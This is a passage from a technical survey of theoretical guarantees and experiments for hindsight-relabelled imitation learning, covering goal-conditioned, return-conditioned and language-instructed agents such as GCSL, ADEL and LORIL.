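$$\tilde\pi(a \mid s, e) \propto \beta(a \mid s, e)\; \frac{\pi(a \mid s, e)}{\pi_N(a \mid s)}$$

The ratio measures only how much each action helps with $e$, and multiplying it by $\beta(a \mid s, e)$ applies this to the policy the agent actually used for $e$. In the two-action example, the ratio for B is 4/3 times as large for $y$ as for $x$ in every round. A policy that already takes $y$ keeps taking it, and a policy that starts with an even split moves steadily towards $y$.

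To prove convergence, Eysenbach and colleagues make one more change, which is to filter the relabelled rollouts. Let $\tau$ be a rollout collected under command $e$ that fulfilled $e'$. The trainer may use it as an example of $e'$ only if the policy for $e'$ would have produced it with the same probability as the policy for $e$, to within a factor of $1 \pm \eta$. The remaining shortfall is then at most $2\gamma\eta/(1-\gamma)^2$, where $\gamma$ is the discount factor. With $\gamma = 0.99$ this bound is 19,800$\eta$. The shortfall can't exceed 1 anyway, so the bound is informative only if $\eta$ is below about 0.00005. An agent whose policies differ between commands would then have to discard most of its relabelled rollouts, and with them much of the coverage that relabelling provides. Eysenbach and colleagues did not use the filter in their main experiments.

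The correction made almost no difference on the original GCSL benchmark, where the median gain was 3%. The median gain was 149% when the data came mostly from deliberately suboptimal actions, and 62% with a narrower range of goals. The researchers suspect that the original benchmark happens to be easy because its data are close to uniform. The test with narrowed goals used the same goals for training and evaluation, so it measured the harm from merging, not performance on unfamiliar intents. The correction also can't help with an intent that no rollout fulfilled, because the data don't define $\pi(a \mid s, e)$.

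Eysenbach and colleagues conclude from the analysis that the trainer should choose commands whose policies average to a good starting point for the tasks that matter, because each command issued adds its policy to the next average. If only one outcome matters, the trainer can command it every time. The merging step then disappears, and with exact updates the procedure converges to the best policy for that outcome.

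This works only if the agent sometimes achieves the outcome. On the line, commanding +40 doesn't help if the agent ignores that command. It is better to command +36, if the agent can follow that command, and then take a few random steps. That is one reading of "a good starting point", but Eysenbach and colleagues don't work out which tasks to command, and they list this as a limitation.

Another question is whether some rollouts should count as failures at every task, which amounts to discarding them. In a small test with the tasks "go far left" and "go far right", discarding the middling rollouts helped when data were plentiful but hurt when data were scarce.

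### Conditions for requests stated as returns

When the intent is a total reward, the coverage condition can be written as a single number. Brandfonbrener and colleagues consider a policy $\beta$ that collects rollouts of $H$ steps, earning between 0 and 1 at each step. A learner imitates these rollouts, each labeled with its return. At test time, someone requests the return $f(s_1)$ from starting state $s_1$. The paper's first theorem assumes unlimited data and three conditions.

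1. From every starting state, $\beta$ earns exactly the requested return with probability at least $c$, which is above zero. This is return coverage.
2. At each step, the reward and the next state follow fixed rules, except with probability at most $\epsilon$.
3. After each reward, the request falls by the amount received.

The learned policy's average return then falls short of the request by at most

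$$\epsilon\left(\frac{1}{c} + 2\right)H^2$$

The $1/c$ comes from the denominator in Bayes' rule, and it multiplies the noise. As a rough example, suppose one rollout in 1,000 earns a return of 10 by accident. If one rollout in ten is labeled 10, accidents make up 1% of those examples. If only one in 1,000 is, they may all be accidents, in which case the learner will imitate whatever the agent happened to be doing.

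When $\epsilon = 0$, the shortfall is zero however small $c$ is. So in a deterministic environment with unlimited data, conditioning on a rare return works as well as conditioning on a common one, which matches the result for perfect imitation on the line. To get the best policy this way, the user also has to know the best achievable return in advance and ask for it.

Brandfonbrener and colleagues show with two one-step examples that the dependence on noise is real. In the first, the agent has a single action, which gives a return of 1 with probability $\epsilon$. A request for 1 is covered, but no policy can fulfil it reliably. In the second, a safe action always gives $1-\epsilon$, and a risky action gives 1 with probability $\epsilon$ and 0 otherwise. Only the risky action ever gives 1, so a policy asked for 1 always chooses it. With $\epsilon = 0.01$, the policy's average return is 0.01,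 whereas the safe action would give 0.99.

Conditioning on 0.99 instead would fix that, but a lower target doesn't fix their third example, which has the same structure as the doorway with a wide and a slippery way. The good action gives a reward of 1 with probability $1-\epsilon$ but is rare in the data. The bad action gives a reward of 1 with probability $\epsilon$ but is common, and the two actions produce equal numbers of successes. A policy conditioned on a reward of 1 therefore picks each action half the time.

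A second theorem covers limited data. It compares the learned policy $\hat\pi_f$ with the ideal policy $\pi_f$ that unlimited data would give:

$$J(\pi_f) - J(\hat\pi_f) \le \frac{C_f}{c}\, H^2 \sqrt{2L(\hat\pi)}$$

Here $L(\hat\pi)$ is the expected imitation error on data from $\beta$, and $C_f$ limits how much more often $\pi_f$ visits any state than $\beta$ does. Return coverage must now hold at every state, not just at the initial state.

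This bound describes the mismatch between requested and achieved intents quite directly. Training minimises an average over the returns that occur in the data. If the requested return has a share $c$ of that average, the policy's error on the request can be $1/c$ times the average error that the loss measures. The error falls only with the fourth root of the number of rollouts $N$, so making up for a tenfold drop in coverage takes 10,000 times as many rollouts. The paper does not establish whether the fourth root is the best possible rate. The factor $1/c$ is unavoidable, though, and the paper's example of a misleading first choice shows that it can grow exponentially with the length of the task.

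### Requests for returns that are not in the data

If no rollout from a state earned the requested return, $c$ is zero, neither theorem applies, and Bayes' rule leaves the policy undefined. Brandfonbrener and colleagues give a two-step example with unlimited data. Half of the rollouts that start at $s_0$ move to $s_2$, where they always take the unrewarded action. Other rollouts start at $s_1$ and end with the rewarded action at $s_2$. The data contain both steps of a rewarded route from $s_0$, but every rollout that starts at $s_0$ has a return of 0.

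A request for 1 from $s_0$ is therefore undefined. A request for 0 is defined and takes the agent to $s_2$ half the time, but the agent collects the reward only if the user then raises the request to 1. Even with this unusual step, the agent succeeds at most half the time, and it never succeeds under the normal procedure. A method that learns values step by step easily finds the route.

In practice, a neural network's output for an unseen return might still be sensible. Brandfonbrener and colleagues tested this with a simulated point that has to get around a wall to a goal. In the easier dataset, some rollouts go upwards from the start and others go from the left side to the goal. A simple network given only the current state and the requested return did almost as well as value learning. The harder dataset adds rollouts that go rightwards from the start, and the same network failed on it.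 They conclude that the unfamiliar request never guided the network, which instead followed the most common behaviour from the start. In the easier dataset, that behaviour happened to lead to places where the labels pointed to the goal.

A decision transformer, a network that also receives the history of the rollout, failed even on the easier dataset. Every recorded rollout from the start continued to the top of the map, so the decision transformer did too.

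Another of their experiments used one set of random-walk data under three reward functions. The goal was in the centre, and the walks drifted towards the top right. Return-conditioned policies performed well when the reward rose gradually towards the goal, but struggled when only the goal gave a reward. In the third version, each step in a ring around the goal gave a reward of -1. A walk that touched the goal usually lost more in the ring than it gained, and the policies never learned to achieve a positive return. Only the reward labels differed between the three versions, so coverage depends on how the trainer labels the rollouts as well as on what they contain.

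### Repeating the loop with unlimited data

Most of these results concern a single round of training. *On the Convergence and Stability of Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning* studies repeated rounds. It assumes a finite environment, unlimited samples, a learner that fits them perfectly, and a first policy that gives every action a positive probability.

In a deterministic environment, the policies converge to an optimal one. If the environment is close enough to deterministic, performance stays near-optimal. For infinitely many rounds, the paper proves this in two special cases, one of which requires the deterministic environment to have a unique optimal policy. Its only fully general proof is for a variant that mixes some uniformly random action into the policy at every round. In other environments the method can be unstable. In one noisy environment, an arbitrarily small change to the dynamics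 makes the success rate jump.

The paper's coverage assumption is easy to miss because it appears in the description of the first policy. The paper defines a set of critical states, each a combination of state, remaining time and goal that the agent can encounter and from which the goal is achievable. If the first policy tries everything and samples are unlimited, the first round covers all of them. The paper proves that they stay covered in every later round, even with noise, as long as each action keeps some chance of its usual result. The policy is uniformly random outside the covered combinations. This does no harm in a deterministic environment, because the agent couldn't have reached an uncovered goal anyway.

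In this theory, an intent is missing from the data only if it is impossible. For the agent on the line, +60 is possible but missing from its 10,000 rollouts, so the convergence result doesn't apply.

The paper also shows that without relabelling, if the trainer keeps only rollouts that fulfilled their own command, the method becomes reward-weighted regression, an older algorithm that converges to an optimal policy even in random environments. But this leaves far fewer examples. On the line, with commands spread evenly over 101 positions, about 99 of the first 10,000 random rollouts would qualify. Relabelling keeps the rest, but it also merges commands, which can make a policy worse.

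### Which fault each proof concerns

| Result | Condition on coverage | Fault |
|---|---|---|
| Lower bound, Ghosh and colleagues | The old policy sometimes reaches each goal | Missing intents get zero weight |
| Deterministic guarantee, Ghosh and colleagues | Every sequence of actions has some chance | Excludes all three by assumption |
| Matching of distributions, *Understanding Hindsight Goal Relabeling* | None | Missing intent |
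| Counterexamples to improvement, Eysenbach and colleagues | Satisfied | Poor route |
| Unlimited-data theorem and one-step examples, Brandfonbrener and colleagues | The request has probability at least $c$ from the start | Poor route, through luck |
| Limited-data theorem, Brandfonbrener and colleagues | The request has probability at least $c$ at every state | Intents that are rare but not missing |
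| Two-step example, Brandfonbrener and colleagues | Violated | Missing pairing |
| Convergence over many rounds, *On the Convergence and Stability* | The first policy tries every action, with unlimited samples | Poor route |

The theorems that guarantee good performance all assume that the agent has some chance of fulfilling the intent while it collects data. Failure on an intent missing from that data therefore doesn't contradict them, and success requires a kind of generalisation they don't cover. Explaining this generalisation takes assumptions about the learner as well as the data. A generalisation bound for unseen goals, which accompanies some of the experiments on fixed datasets, makes both kinds of assumption.

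## Proofs for agents taught by descriptions of their behaviour

The trainer can label any rollout when the intent is a place or a total reward, because it knows the labelling rule, but only the teacher knows the rule when the intent is a sentence. The agent sees one description per rollout and later has to act on sentences from users. Nguyen and colleagues prove that, under strong assumptions, repeated rounds of imitation can converge to the right behaviour in this setting. *Provable Interactive Learning with Hindsight Instruction Feedback* bounds how much any agent loses while it learns.

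### The rollouts that requests call for

Suppose an ideal agent answered every request. Each request $x$, made in a starting state $s$, would then come with a rollout $e$ that fulfils it. Let $P^*$ describe how often each pair would occur. There are two ways to factor the probability of a pair:

$$P^*(x \mid s)\, P^*(e \mid s, x) = P^*(e \mid s)\, P^*(x \mid e)$$

(The last factor leaves out $s$ because the rollout includes its starting state.) Dividing by $P^*(x \mid s)$, which is the same for every rollout, gives

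$$P^*(e \mid s, x) \propto P^*(e \mid s)\, P^*(x \mid e)$$

The left side is the behaviour the agent has to learn. The teacher provides samples of $P^*(x \mid e)$, as long as its descriptions resemble users' requests. The agent still lacks $P^*(e \mid s)$, which is how often users' requests, taken together, call for each rollout. If the agent could draw rollouts from this distribution and have the teacher describe them, plain imitation would be enough. But finding the distribution requires knowing the right response to every request, which is what the agent is trying to learn.

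Relabelled imitation uses the frequencies of the agent's own rollouts instead. In an invented example, some rollouts go through a doorway and on to the kitchen, while others go through it, turn round and wander back. The teacher describes both kinds as "go through the door" half the time, and otherwise describes the kitchen trips as "go to the kitchen" and the aimless rollouts as "wander about". Users make the door and kitchen requests equally often, always want a trip to the kitchen, and never ask the agent to wander about, so $P^*(e \mid s)$ is 1 for the kitchen trip and 0 for the aimless rollout. If only one random rollout in 200 is a kitchen trip, an agent that imitates the data will respond to "go through the door" with a kitchen trip once in 200 attempts.

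### Convergence over repeated rounds

ADEL, the algorithm that Nguyen and colleagues propose, estimates the missing distribution as it trains. The agent repeatedly attempts users' requests, the teacher describes each rollout, and the agent learns to reproduce the rollout when given that description. The practical version also mixes in rollouts from a separate exploration policy, but the version in the proof uses only the agent's own.

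In the doorway example, "go to the kitchen" describes only kitchen trips. If the agent fits its data exactly, it learns to fulfil this request every time, even if examples of it are rare. In the next round, half of the requests name the kitchen, so about half of the rollouts are kitchen trips. After imitating these rollouts, the agent responds to "go through the door" with a kitchen trip about 50% of the time. The next two rounds raise this to 75% and then 88%.

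The convergence theorem covers tasks with a single action $a$. Let $P_n(a \mid s)$ be how often the agent takes action $a$ in round $n$, averaged over users' requests, and let $|A|$ be the number of actions. If the agent starts with uniformly random actions, then after $t$ rounds

$$\left\lVert P^*(a \mid s) - \frac{1}{t}\sum_{n=1}^{t} P_n(a \mid s) \right\rVert_2 \le \frac{1}{\sigma_{\min}(s)} \sqrt{\frac{2 \ln |A|}{t}}$$

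The left side is the distance between the ideal action frequencies and the agent's running average. The proof tracks the KL divergence between the ideal frequencies and the agent's current ones. Each round reduces this divergence by at least the KL divergence between the requested distribution and the distribution of descriptions the teacher gave in that round. The total reduction can't exceed $\ln |A|$, so requests and descriptions can't stay far apart for many rounds.

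The proof then has to show that matching descriptions leads to matching actions, which depends on $\sigma_{\min}(s)$. This is the minimum singular value of a table with a column for each action and a row for each description, where each entry is how often the teacher uses that description for that action. It measures the least that the mix of descriptions can change when the mix of actions changes by a given amount. If it is zero, two different mixes of actions can produce the same mix of descriptions, and the agent can't tell which mix of actions users want.

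In the doorway example, $\sigma_{\min}$ is 0.5. If the teacher instead described 99 in 100 aimless rollouts the same way as kitchen trips, and the remaining one as "wander about", $\sigma_{\min}$ would fall to about 0.007, and the same guarantee would take about 5,000 times as many rounds.

Nguyen and colleagues consider the theorem suitable for very large action sets because the bound grows only with the logarithm of $|A|$. But $\sigma_{\min}$ is zero whenever there are more actions than descriptions. It can also be small even if every description is unambiguous. For example, if the teacher chooses evenly among 100 paraphrases for some action, $\sigma_{\min}$ is at most 0.1.

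### Restrictions on the convergence theorem

The theorem covers single-step tasks. It applies to a longer rollout only if the agent chooses the whole sequence of actions at the start, so that the sequence counts as one action. Nguyen and colleagues leave more general settings to future work.

The proof assumes unlimited rollouts in every round and a policy class that can represent the exact solution. For a limited number of rollouts $m$, Nguyen and colleagues cite a bound on the fitting error that shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{m}$. But this bound, like GCSL's training loss, gives no weight to requests missing from the agent's own data. If the agent in the doorway example collected only 100 random rollouts, there would be a 61% chance that none was a kitchen trip. In that case, it would have no example of "go to the kitchen", and the improvement described above couldn't start.

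The teacher also has to be perfectly consistent, which is a stronger condition than being truthful. Nguyen and colleagues define the correct descriptions of an action by what the ideal agent would do, so a consistent teacher uses a request to describe an action only if the ideal agent would sometimes answer that request with that action. In the two-action example from Eysenbach and colleagues, truthful labels make the policy steadily worse at task B because they include successes of the less reliable action $x$. A consistent teacher would never describe $x$ as B, because the ideal agent never uses $x$ for B. The assumption therefore removes poor ways of fulfilling a request from the labels before learning begins.

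The definition also doesn't specify how to describe actions that the ideal agent would never take, which probably include most of what a random agent does. The proof works only if the teacher describes these actions in some fixed way, as with the aimless rollouts in the example.

After matching the overall action frequencies, the agent still needs a policy for following requests. To get one, it collects data with the average of its past policies and imitates that data once more. Nguyen and colleagues prove that this policy converges to the ideal one for every request that users make. Its remaining error can be as large as $2/P^*(x \mid s)$ times the error in the action frequencies, a factor of 2,000 for a request with probability 1/1,000.

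### How much an agent loses while it learns

*Provable Interactive Learning with Hindsight Instruction Feedback* measures an agent's performance throughout training. In round $t$, the world presents a context $s_t$, such as the layout of a house, and an instruction $x_t$. The agent gives a response $y_t$, which may be a whole trajectory. The teacher then describes the response with an instruction $x'_t$, drawn from a fixed distribution $P(x \mid y_t, s_t)$ that the agent doesn't know.

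The agent never receives a reward, but the analysis gives it a hidden one, $P(x_t \mid y_t, s_t)$. This is the probability that the teacher would describe the response with the instruction that the agent was given. Regret is the total shortfall compared with the best possible responses:

$$\text{Reg}(T) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \left( \max_{y} P(x_t \mid y, s_t) - P(x_t \mid y_t, s_t) \right)$$

If regret grows more slowly than $T$, the average shortfall per round tends to zero. An adversary may choose each instruction based on everything that has happened so far, so guarantees in this setting don't depend on any particular distribution of instructions.

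The paper proves that, without further assumptions, regret must grow with the number of possible responses. The construction has one context, $K$ responses, and two instructions, A and B, which occur equally often. For all but one of the responses, the teacher picks A or B with equal probability. For the remaining response, which I'll call the distinguished response, the teacher picks A with probability $1/2 + \sqrt{K/T}$, which requires $T$ to be at least $4K$. The best answer to A is the distinguished response, and the best answer to B is any other. Each wrong choice adds $\sqrt{K/T}$ to the regret, and the agent doesn't know which response is the distinguished one.

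With 100 responses and 10,000 rounds, the distinguished response gets A 60% of the time. Telling a coin with that bias from a fair one takes on the order of 100 tosses, and 10,000 rounds are enough to try each response exactly 100 times. For any number of responses and rounds, the construction sets the bias near the limit of what the agent could detect by trying each response equally often.

The proof compares these worlds with one in which every response is a fair coin. There, at least half of the responses get no more than $2T/K$ tries on average. If one of them were the distinguished response, the agent's observations would look much the same, so the agent can't reliably adapt to it. For any algorithm, at least one choice of distinguished response leads to wrong answers in at least $T/8$ rounds with probability at least $1/(4e)$, or about 9%. At $\sqrt{K/T}$ per wrong answer, the regret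 is then at least

$$\frac{\sqrt{KT}}{8}$$

The result holds for $K$ of at least 22 and $T$ of at least 434. With 100 responses and 10,000 rounds, it gives a regret of 125.

The bound divided by $T$ falls to 0.01 per round only when $T$ reaches about $156K$, which is $9 \times 10^{16}$ rounds for the ten-character typing task. A robot with four possible moves at each of 50 steps has about $10^{30}$ trajectories. Because $K$ grows exponentially with trajectory length, learning long trajectories this way is intractable unless descriptions of some responses provide information about others.

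Both instructions are familiar in this construction. The teacher uses each about half the time from the first round, so coverage is nearly perfect. The problem is hard because the difference between responses is faint, and the agent has to look for it in each response separately. A missing intent causes a different difficulty. If one string out of $K$ always got instruction A and the others never did, the agent could try each string once and would make no more mistakes after finding the right one. Trying every string is still hopeless when the strings are long, but the regret would eventually stop growing.

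The theorem about ADEL doesn't cover the lower-bound worlds, because with only two descriptions and more than two responses, $\sigma_{\min}$ is zero.

### Low-rank teachers and LORIL

To avoid the dependence on $K$, the paper assumes that the teacher's distribution has the form

$$P(x \mid y, s) = f^*(x)^\top g^*(y, s)$$

Here $g^*(y,s)$ is a list of $d$ numerical features that summarise the response, and $f^*(x)$ is a list of $d$ weights for the instruction. This is the low-rank assumption, and it is useful when $d$ is much smaller than the number of responses. For example, $g^*$ could have one entry per room, equal to 1 for the room where the trajectory ends and 0 for the others. The weights $f^*(x)$ would then be how often the teacher uses instruction $x$ for trajectories that end in each room. The agent is given $g^*$ but has to learn $f^*$.

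The algorithm, LORIL, does the following in each round.

1. Fit weights $\hat f_t$ to all past descriptions by maximum likelihood.
2. Summarise the features of all past responses in a matrix, $\hat\Sigma_t = \lambda_t I + \sum_{\ell<t} g^*(y_\ell, s_\ell)\, g^*(y_\ell, s_\ell)^\top$, with $\lambda_t = 1/t$.
3. Choose the response that maximises $\hat f_t(x_t)^\top g^*(y, s_t) + b_t(y, s_t)$, where the bonus $b_t$ is proportional to $\sqrt{g^*(y,s_t)^\top\, \hat\Sigma_t^{-1}\, g^*(y,s_t)}$.
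4. Add the teacher's description of the response to the data.

The bonus is larger for responses whose features are less familiar. With one feature per room, it is proportional to $1/\sqrt{n + \lambda_t}$ for a room that the agent has visited $n$ times. When $\lambda_t$ is small, a room with 100 visits therefore gets about a tenth of the bonus of a room with one. The bonus doesn't depend on the instruction, so an agent told to go to the window may go to the kitchen instead to get the teacher's description of it.

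With probability at least $1 - 3\delta$, LORIL's regret is at most of order

$$\sqrt{d\,T \log(T|\mathcal{F}|/\delta)}$$

apart from a further logarithmic factor and a term that depends on the size of the features and weights. $\mathcal{F}$ is the set of candidate weight functions, and it has to contain $f^*$. The number of responses doesn't appear in the bound, and neither does the number of instructions. But if every instruction has its own unrelated weights, $\log|\mathcal{F}|$ grows in proportion to the number of instructions. Avoiding this requires structure that instructions share, such as common words.

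The definition of regret also makes the guarantee weak when the teacher's language is varied. Suppose the teacher has 1,000 equally likely phrasings for each behaviour. A perfect response then has a hidden reward of 0.001, so regret can't exceed $T/1000$ even if the agent learns nothing. With $d = 10$, LORIL's bound improves on $T/1000$ only after 10 million rounds, ignoring constants and logarithms.

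### Two small experiments

The first experiment used a randomly generated teacher that satisfied the low-rank assumption, with 2,000 instructions, 10 responses and $d = 10$. The baselines were random responses, a greedy agent without the bonus, and a greedy agent that sometimes responded at random. The researchers tuned the algorithms' settings to minimise final regret and averaged the results over three runs. LORIL's regret was 12.3% lower than the next best method's.

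This suggests that the bonus helps, but the experiment couldn't show a benefit from low rank. A table of probabilities with ten responses has rank at most 10, so setting $d$ to 10 imposes no restriction.

In the second experiment, the agent saw an instruction such as "A red circle" and chose among five images of coloured shapes. The teacher wasn't low-rank, and the environment didn't provide $g^*$. The researchers obtained features from an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress and reconstruct images, which they had trained on images from the same environment. Over five runs, LORIL's regret was 4.8% lower than that of the next best method. The researchers note that they didn't design the tasks to make exploration difficult. A random choice among the five images is right at least one time in five, far more often than a robot moving at random would complete a long route.

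### How much the known features assume

The worlds in the lower bound are already low-rank. If every ordinary response has the features $(1, 0)$ and the distinguished one has $(0, 1)$, the weights for A are $(1/2,\; 1/2 + \sqrt{K/T})$ and those for B are $(1/2,\; 1/2 - \sqrt{K/T})$. So $d$ is 2, however large $K$ is.

LORIL's regret on these worlds doesn't grow with $K$, because the agent receives $g^*$, which identifies the distinguished response before the first round. The agent only has to find out whether that response favours A or B. If it didn't know $g^*$, the lower bound would apply in full, even though the worlds have rank 2. Knowing the features therefore makes the problem tractable, and low rank alone isn't enough. The paper says the problem is substantially harder when $g^*$ is unknown and leaves a sharper analysis to future work.

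A robot that can compute $g^*(y, s)$ already knows a lot. If the response is a sequence of motor commands and the features record where the robot ends up, computing $g^*(y, s)$ means predicting where the commands lead. An agent that can do this in the four-room task can pick commands that end in the kitchen, go there because the bonus is high, and learn from the teacher what the place is called, so it only has to learn the teacher's vocabulary. In GCSL, an agent that starts from random behaviour has to learn from its rollouts how to get to the kitchen.

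The paper suggests using a pretrained model or an autoencoder for the features. An autoencoder trained on random rollouts might represent the kitchen poorly, for the same reason that the policy fails to reach it. The image task didn't have this problem because the researchers could sample images directly from the environment.

LORIL also has to find the response with the highest score. The paper suggests, but doesn't test, drawing candidates from a proposal distribution fitted to past responses when there are too many responses to check. Those candidates would tend to resemble what the agent has already done, so the coverage problem could return at this step.

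### Feedback that also corrects the agent

In *Formalizing Learning from Language Feedback with Provable Guarantees*, Xu, Nie and colleagues (2025) study a broader range of language feedback than descriptions of the rollout, including critiques and corrections. The agent doesn't see its reward. It considers a set of written hypotheses about how the task works and uses a verifier to check whether each one fits the feedback so far.

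Their measure of difficulty is the transfer eluder dimension, which is roughly the length of the longest sequence of actions in which feedback on the earlier actions always leaves the reward of the next one uncertain. They calculate it for a hidden solution of $L$ steps, each from a set $S$ of possible steps. The last column below applies their formulas, ignoring constants, to a solution of ten characters from an alphabet of 30.

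| Feedback on an attempt | Order of the dimension | Ten characters |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the whole solution is right | $\lvert S\rvert^L$ | $5.9 \times 10^{14}$ |
| Position of the first mistake | $\lvert S\rvert L$ | 300 |
| Correction of the first mistake | $L$ | 10 |
| The full solution | 1 | 1 |

Hindsight descriptions are not among these four types, and their usefulness depends on the language. If requests are opaque names for strings, as in one version of the typing task, a description of a failed attempt gives the agent no more information about the original request than "wrong" would, which corresponds to the first row. In the lower-bound worlds, with the instruction fixed at A, the dimension is at least $K-1$, because trying some responses leaves the others as uncertain as before.

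Xu and colleagues also give an algorithm, HELiX, that discards hypotheses that the feedback contradicts. If one action is best under all the remaining hypotheses, HELiX takes it. Otherwise, it takes the best action under the hypothesis with the highest achievable reward. Its regret grows as $T^{3/4}$ times the square root of the dimension, with some further factors. If the verifier's scores have a suitable form, the regret grows as $\sqrt{T}$.

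HELiX doesn't need $g^*$, but it relies on other prior knowledge. The set of hypotheses has to include the true one, the agent has to know what reward each hypothesis implies for each action, and the verifier has to favour the true hypothesis on average. In Xu and colleagues' experiments with Battleship and Minesweeper, a language model generates the hypotheses and scores the actions under each one. They caution that not all language models may be able to do this reliably.

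## Experiments that start from a random policy

The convergence theorem for ADEL assumes unlimited rollouts in every round, so it doesn't show whether an agent with a finite number of rollouts will start to learn. Nguyen and colleagues tested this in 2021 by switching off the part of their algorithm that supplies better-than-random rollouts, and the agent learned almost nothing. Yet GCSL had learned to reach goals from a random policy two years earlier, without such help. Both results come from small networks trained from scratch, whereas current agents usually start from pretrained models. They are still informative about the learning rule, because the networks had no earlier training that could make up for its weaknesses.

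### How ADEL mixes two sources of rollouts

In ADEL, the agent's attempts at a request are only one source of training data. For a starting state $s$ and a request $x$, the algorithm draws a rollout $e$ from a mixture:

$$\tilde P(e \mid s, x) = \lambda\, P_\omega(e \mid s) + (1-\lambda)\, P_\theta(e \mid s, x)$$

$P_\theta$ is the distribution of rollouts that the current policy produces when asked for $x$. $P_\omega$ is a distribution of plausible rollouts that does not depend on $x$. These rollouts need no labels, and Nguyen and colleagues suggest learning the distribution from unlabelled examples or writing a program that generates rollouts. In their experiments, $P_\omega$ was a simple sampler. For a navigation task, it picked a random shortest path of two to six moves from the start. For a regular expression task, it drew from a collection of valid expressions that an existing program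 had generated.

The plausible rollouts are meant to speed up early learning. As the policy improves, its own rollouts shift the mixture towards behaviour that users request.

In practice, a separate collecting policy imitates the mixture. It produces a rollout, the teacher describes it, and the main policy learns to produce that rollout when given the description. The collecting policy trains on the same pair with weight $1-\lambda$, and on the same description paired with an unrelated plausible rollout with weight $\lambda$. The main policy never trains on the plausible rollouts directly, and they affect it only by changing what the collecting policy does. Nguyen and colleagues prefer this to choosing between the two sources at random, because a single network can produce rollouts that partly follow the request.

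### Two tasks and a simulated teacher

In the navigation task, the agent moves through photographed houses with about 117 locations each. It sees a panoramic photo at each location and chooses a neighbouring location to move to. The English requests average 26 words. The shortest route to the goal averages six moves, and the agent can make at most ten. It succeeds if it stops within three metres of the goal.

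In the word-modification task, the agent answers each request with a regular expression of up to 40 characters. For the word "embolden" and the request "replace all n with c", a correct answer is `()(n)()@c`, which gives "emboldec". An answer is correct only if it produces exactly the expected word, so the agent has to learn the syntax of the expressions as well as the meaning of the request. The validation requests use sentence templates that don't occur in training.

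Nguyen and colleagues simulated the teacher because human teachers would have been expensive and hard to reproduce. They built it from a dataset of human-written requests paired with correct results. After each rollout, the teacher compares the agent's result with the correct one for that episode. If the two are close enough, it returns one of the human-written requests for the task. Otherwise, a language model trained on the dataset proposes several descriptions, and the teacher uses its own policy to carry out each one. It discards any description whose result is noticeably different from the agent's, then picks at random from the remaining descriptions and an empty one. In word modification, the teacher receives only five pairs of words, before and after the change, and not the expression itself.

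### Results with and without plausible rollouts

The first three rows of the table are from the ablation, in which Nguyen and colleagues changed only $\lambda$. The other rows are five-run averages for methods that use different feedback. In DAgger, an imitation-learning method, the teacher supplies the correct action for every state the agent visits. In REINFORCE, a reinforcement-learning method, the agent gets a single reward at the end of each rollout. All the agents started from random parameters.

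| Method | Navigation, validation success | Word modification, validation success |
|---|---|---|
| ADEL, $\lambda = 0$ (own rollouts only) | 0.0% | 0.2% |
| ADEL, $\lambda = 1$ (plausible rollouts only) | 29.4% | 55.7% |
| ADEL, $\lambda = 0.5$ | 32.0% | 88.0% |
| DAgger | 35.6% | 92.5% |
| REINFORCE, reward for success only | 22.4% | 0.0% |
| REINFORCE, reward for partial progress | 11.1% | 0.0% |

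With $\lambda = 0$, the agent failed on both tasks, even though a full training run has about 800,000 episodes of navigation or 960,000 of word modification.

Training on plausible rollouts alone left the agent 2.6 percentage points behind the mixture in navigation and 32 points behind in word modification. Nguyen and colleagues attribute the larger gap to their unlabelled expressions, which covered a smaller share of the possible rollouts than their paths did. They report no spread for the ablation, but over five runs of the full method, the standard deviation was about 1 point in navigation and 1.6 in word modification. The 2.6-point gap could therefore be partly chance, while the other gaps are far too large for that.

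The agent seems to need the plausible rollouts mainly early in training. When Nguyen and colleagues halved $\lambda$ at regular intervals, down to a minimum of 0.1, final success changed by less than two points. With the faster of two schedules, the agent reached 85% success on word modification after 368,000 episodes instead of 608,000.

Descriptions were much less efficient feedback than demonstrations. ADEL needed about 406,000 descriptions to reach 30% success in navigation, while DAgger needed 45,000 demonstrations. To reach 85% in word modification, ADEL needed 573,000 descriptions and DAgger 118,000 demonstrations. On the navigation test set, their success rates were almost equal, at 31.9% for ADEL and 32.0% for DAgger.

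### Why the agent failed without them

The reinforcement-learning results help interpret the two failures at $\lambda = 0$. REINFORCE also failed in word modification, where Nguyen and colleagues report that it couldn't learn the syntax. Random typing probably almost never produced the requested change, which would have left both learning rules without successes to learn from. This failure fits the description of a missing intent.

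In navigation, by contrast, an agent rewarded only for success reached 22.4% from random parameters, so random wandering must sometimes have ended at the requested location. Relabelled imitation still got 0.0%, so missing intents can't be the whole explanation. Imitation may have given failed rollouts the same weight as successful ones and so reinforced whatever the agent was already doing. Or the teacher may have described aimless walks badly, since its language model had learned from purposeful routes. The ablation doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

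The teacher's design makes this harder to resolve. It had learned from labelled data and returned human-written requests only when a rollout was nearly correct, so rollouts that resembled sensible routes were more likely to get good labels. Changing $\lambda$ changed both what the rollouts covered and how well the teacher described them. A cleaner test would use a teacher that describes all rollouts equally accurately, including aimless ones.

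The plausible rollouts also contained a lot of knowledge about the tasks. Every path was a shortest path, and every expression had valid syntax. The ablation shows that this knowledge was enough to start learning, but it doesn't show whether something weaker, such as a slightly more directed random walk, would have been enough.

### Goals that random behaviour can reach

GCSL starts with random actions and has no source of plausible rollouts, but mistakes matter less in its tasks. Besides the four-room floor, Ghosh and colleagues tested it on four other simulated tasks, each lasting 50 time steps.

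| Task | Goals, drawn uniformly |
|---|---|
| Four rooms | Any position on the floor |
| Pushing a block with a robot arm | Any positions of the block and the hand in a 40 × 20 cm area |
| Lunar Lander | Positions along the landing region, at rest, on the ground or just above it |
| Opening a cabinet door with a robot arm | Any door angle from 0 to 0.83 radians (about 48 degrees) |
| Turning a valve with a nine-joint claw | Any angle |

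Ghosh and colleagues compared GCSL with a value-learning method that uses hindsight replay and with PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning method without relabelling. They measured the distance to the goal at the last time step and plotted learning curves over five runs. GCSL did much better than both on the pushing and claw tasks and slightly better on Lunar Lander. It was slightly worse than PPO at opening the door.

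GCSL learned much more slowly when the agent kept taking uniformly random actions instead of following its improving policy. So random behaviour covered enough for learning to begin, and the improving policy then collected more useful data than random actions would have. Learning also slowed when the agent trained on only its latest 10,000 steps. Performance fell when the goals used as labels were limited to states reached within three steps, which removed the examples of distant goals.

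When the policy also received the time remaining, it learned Lunar Lander faster but did worse at the pushing task. Ghosh and colleagues attribute the worse pushing to less effective exploration. With 200 expert rollouts added to the initial data, the policy learned pushing faster than it did from scratch.

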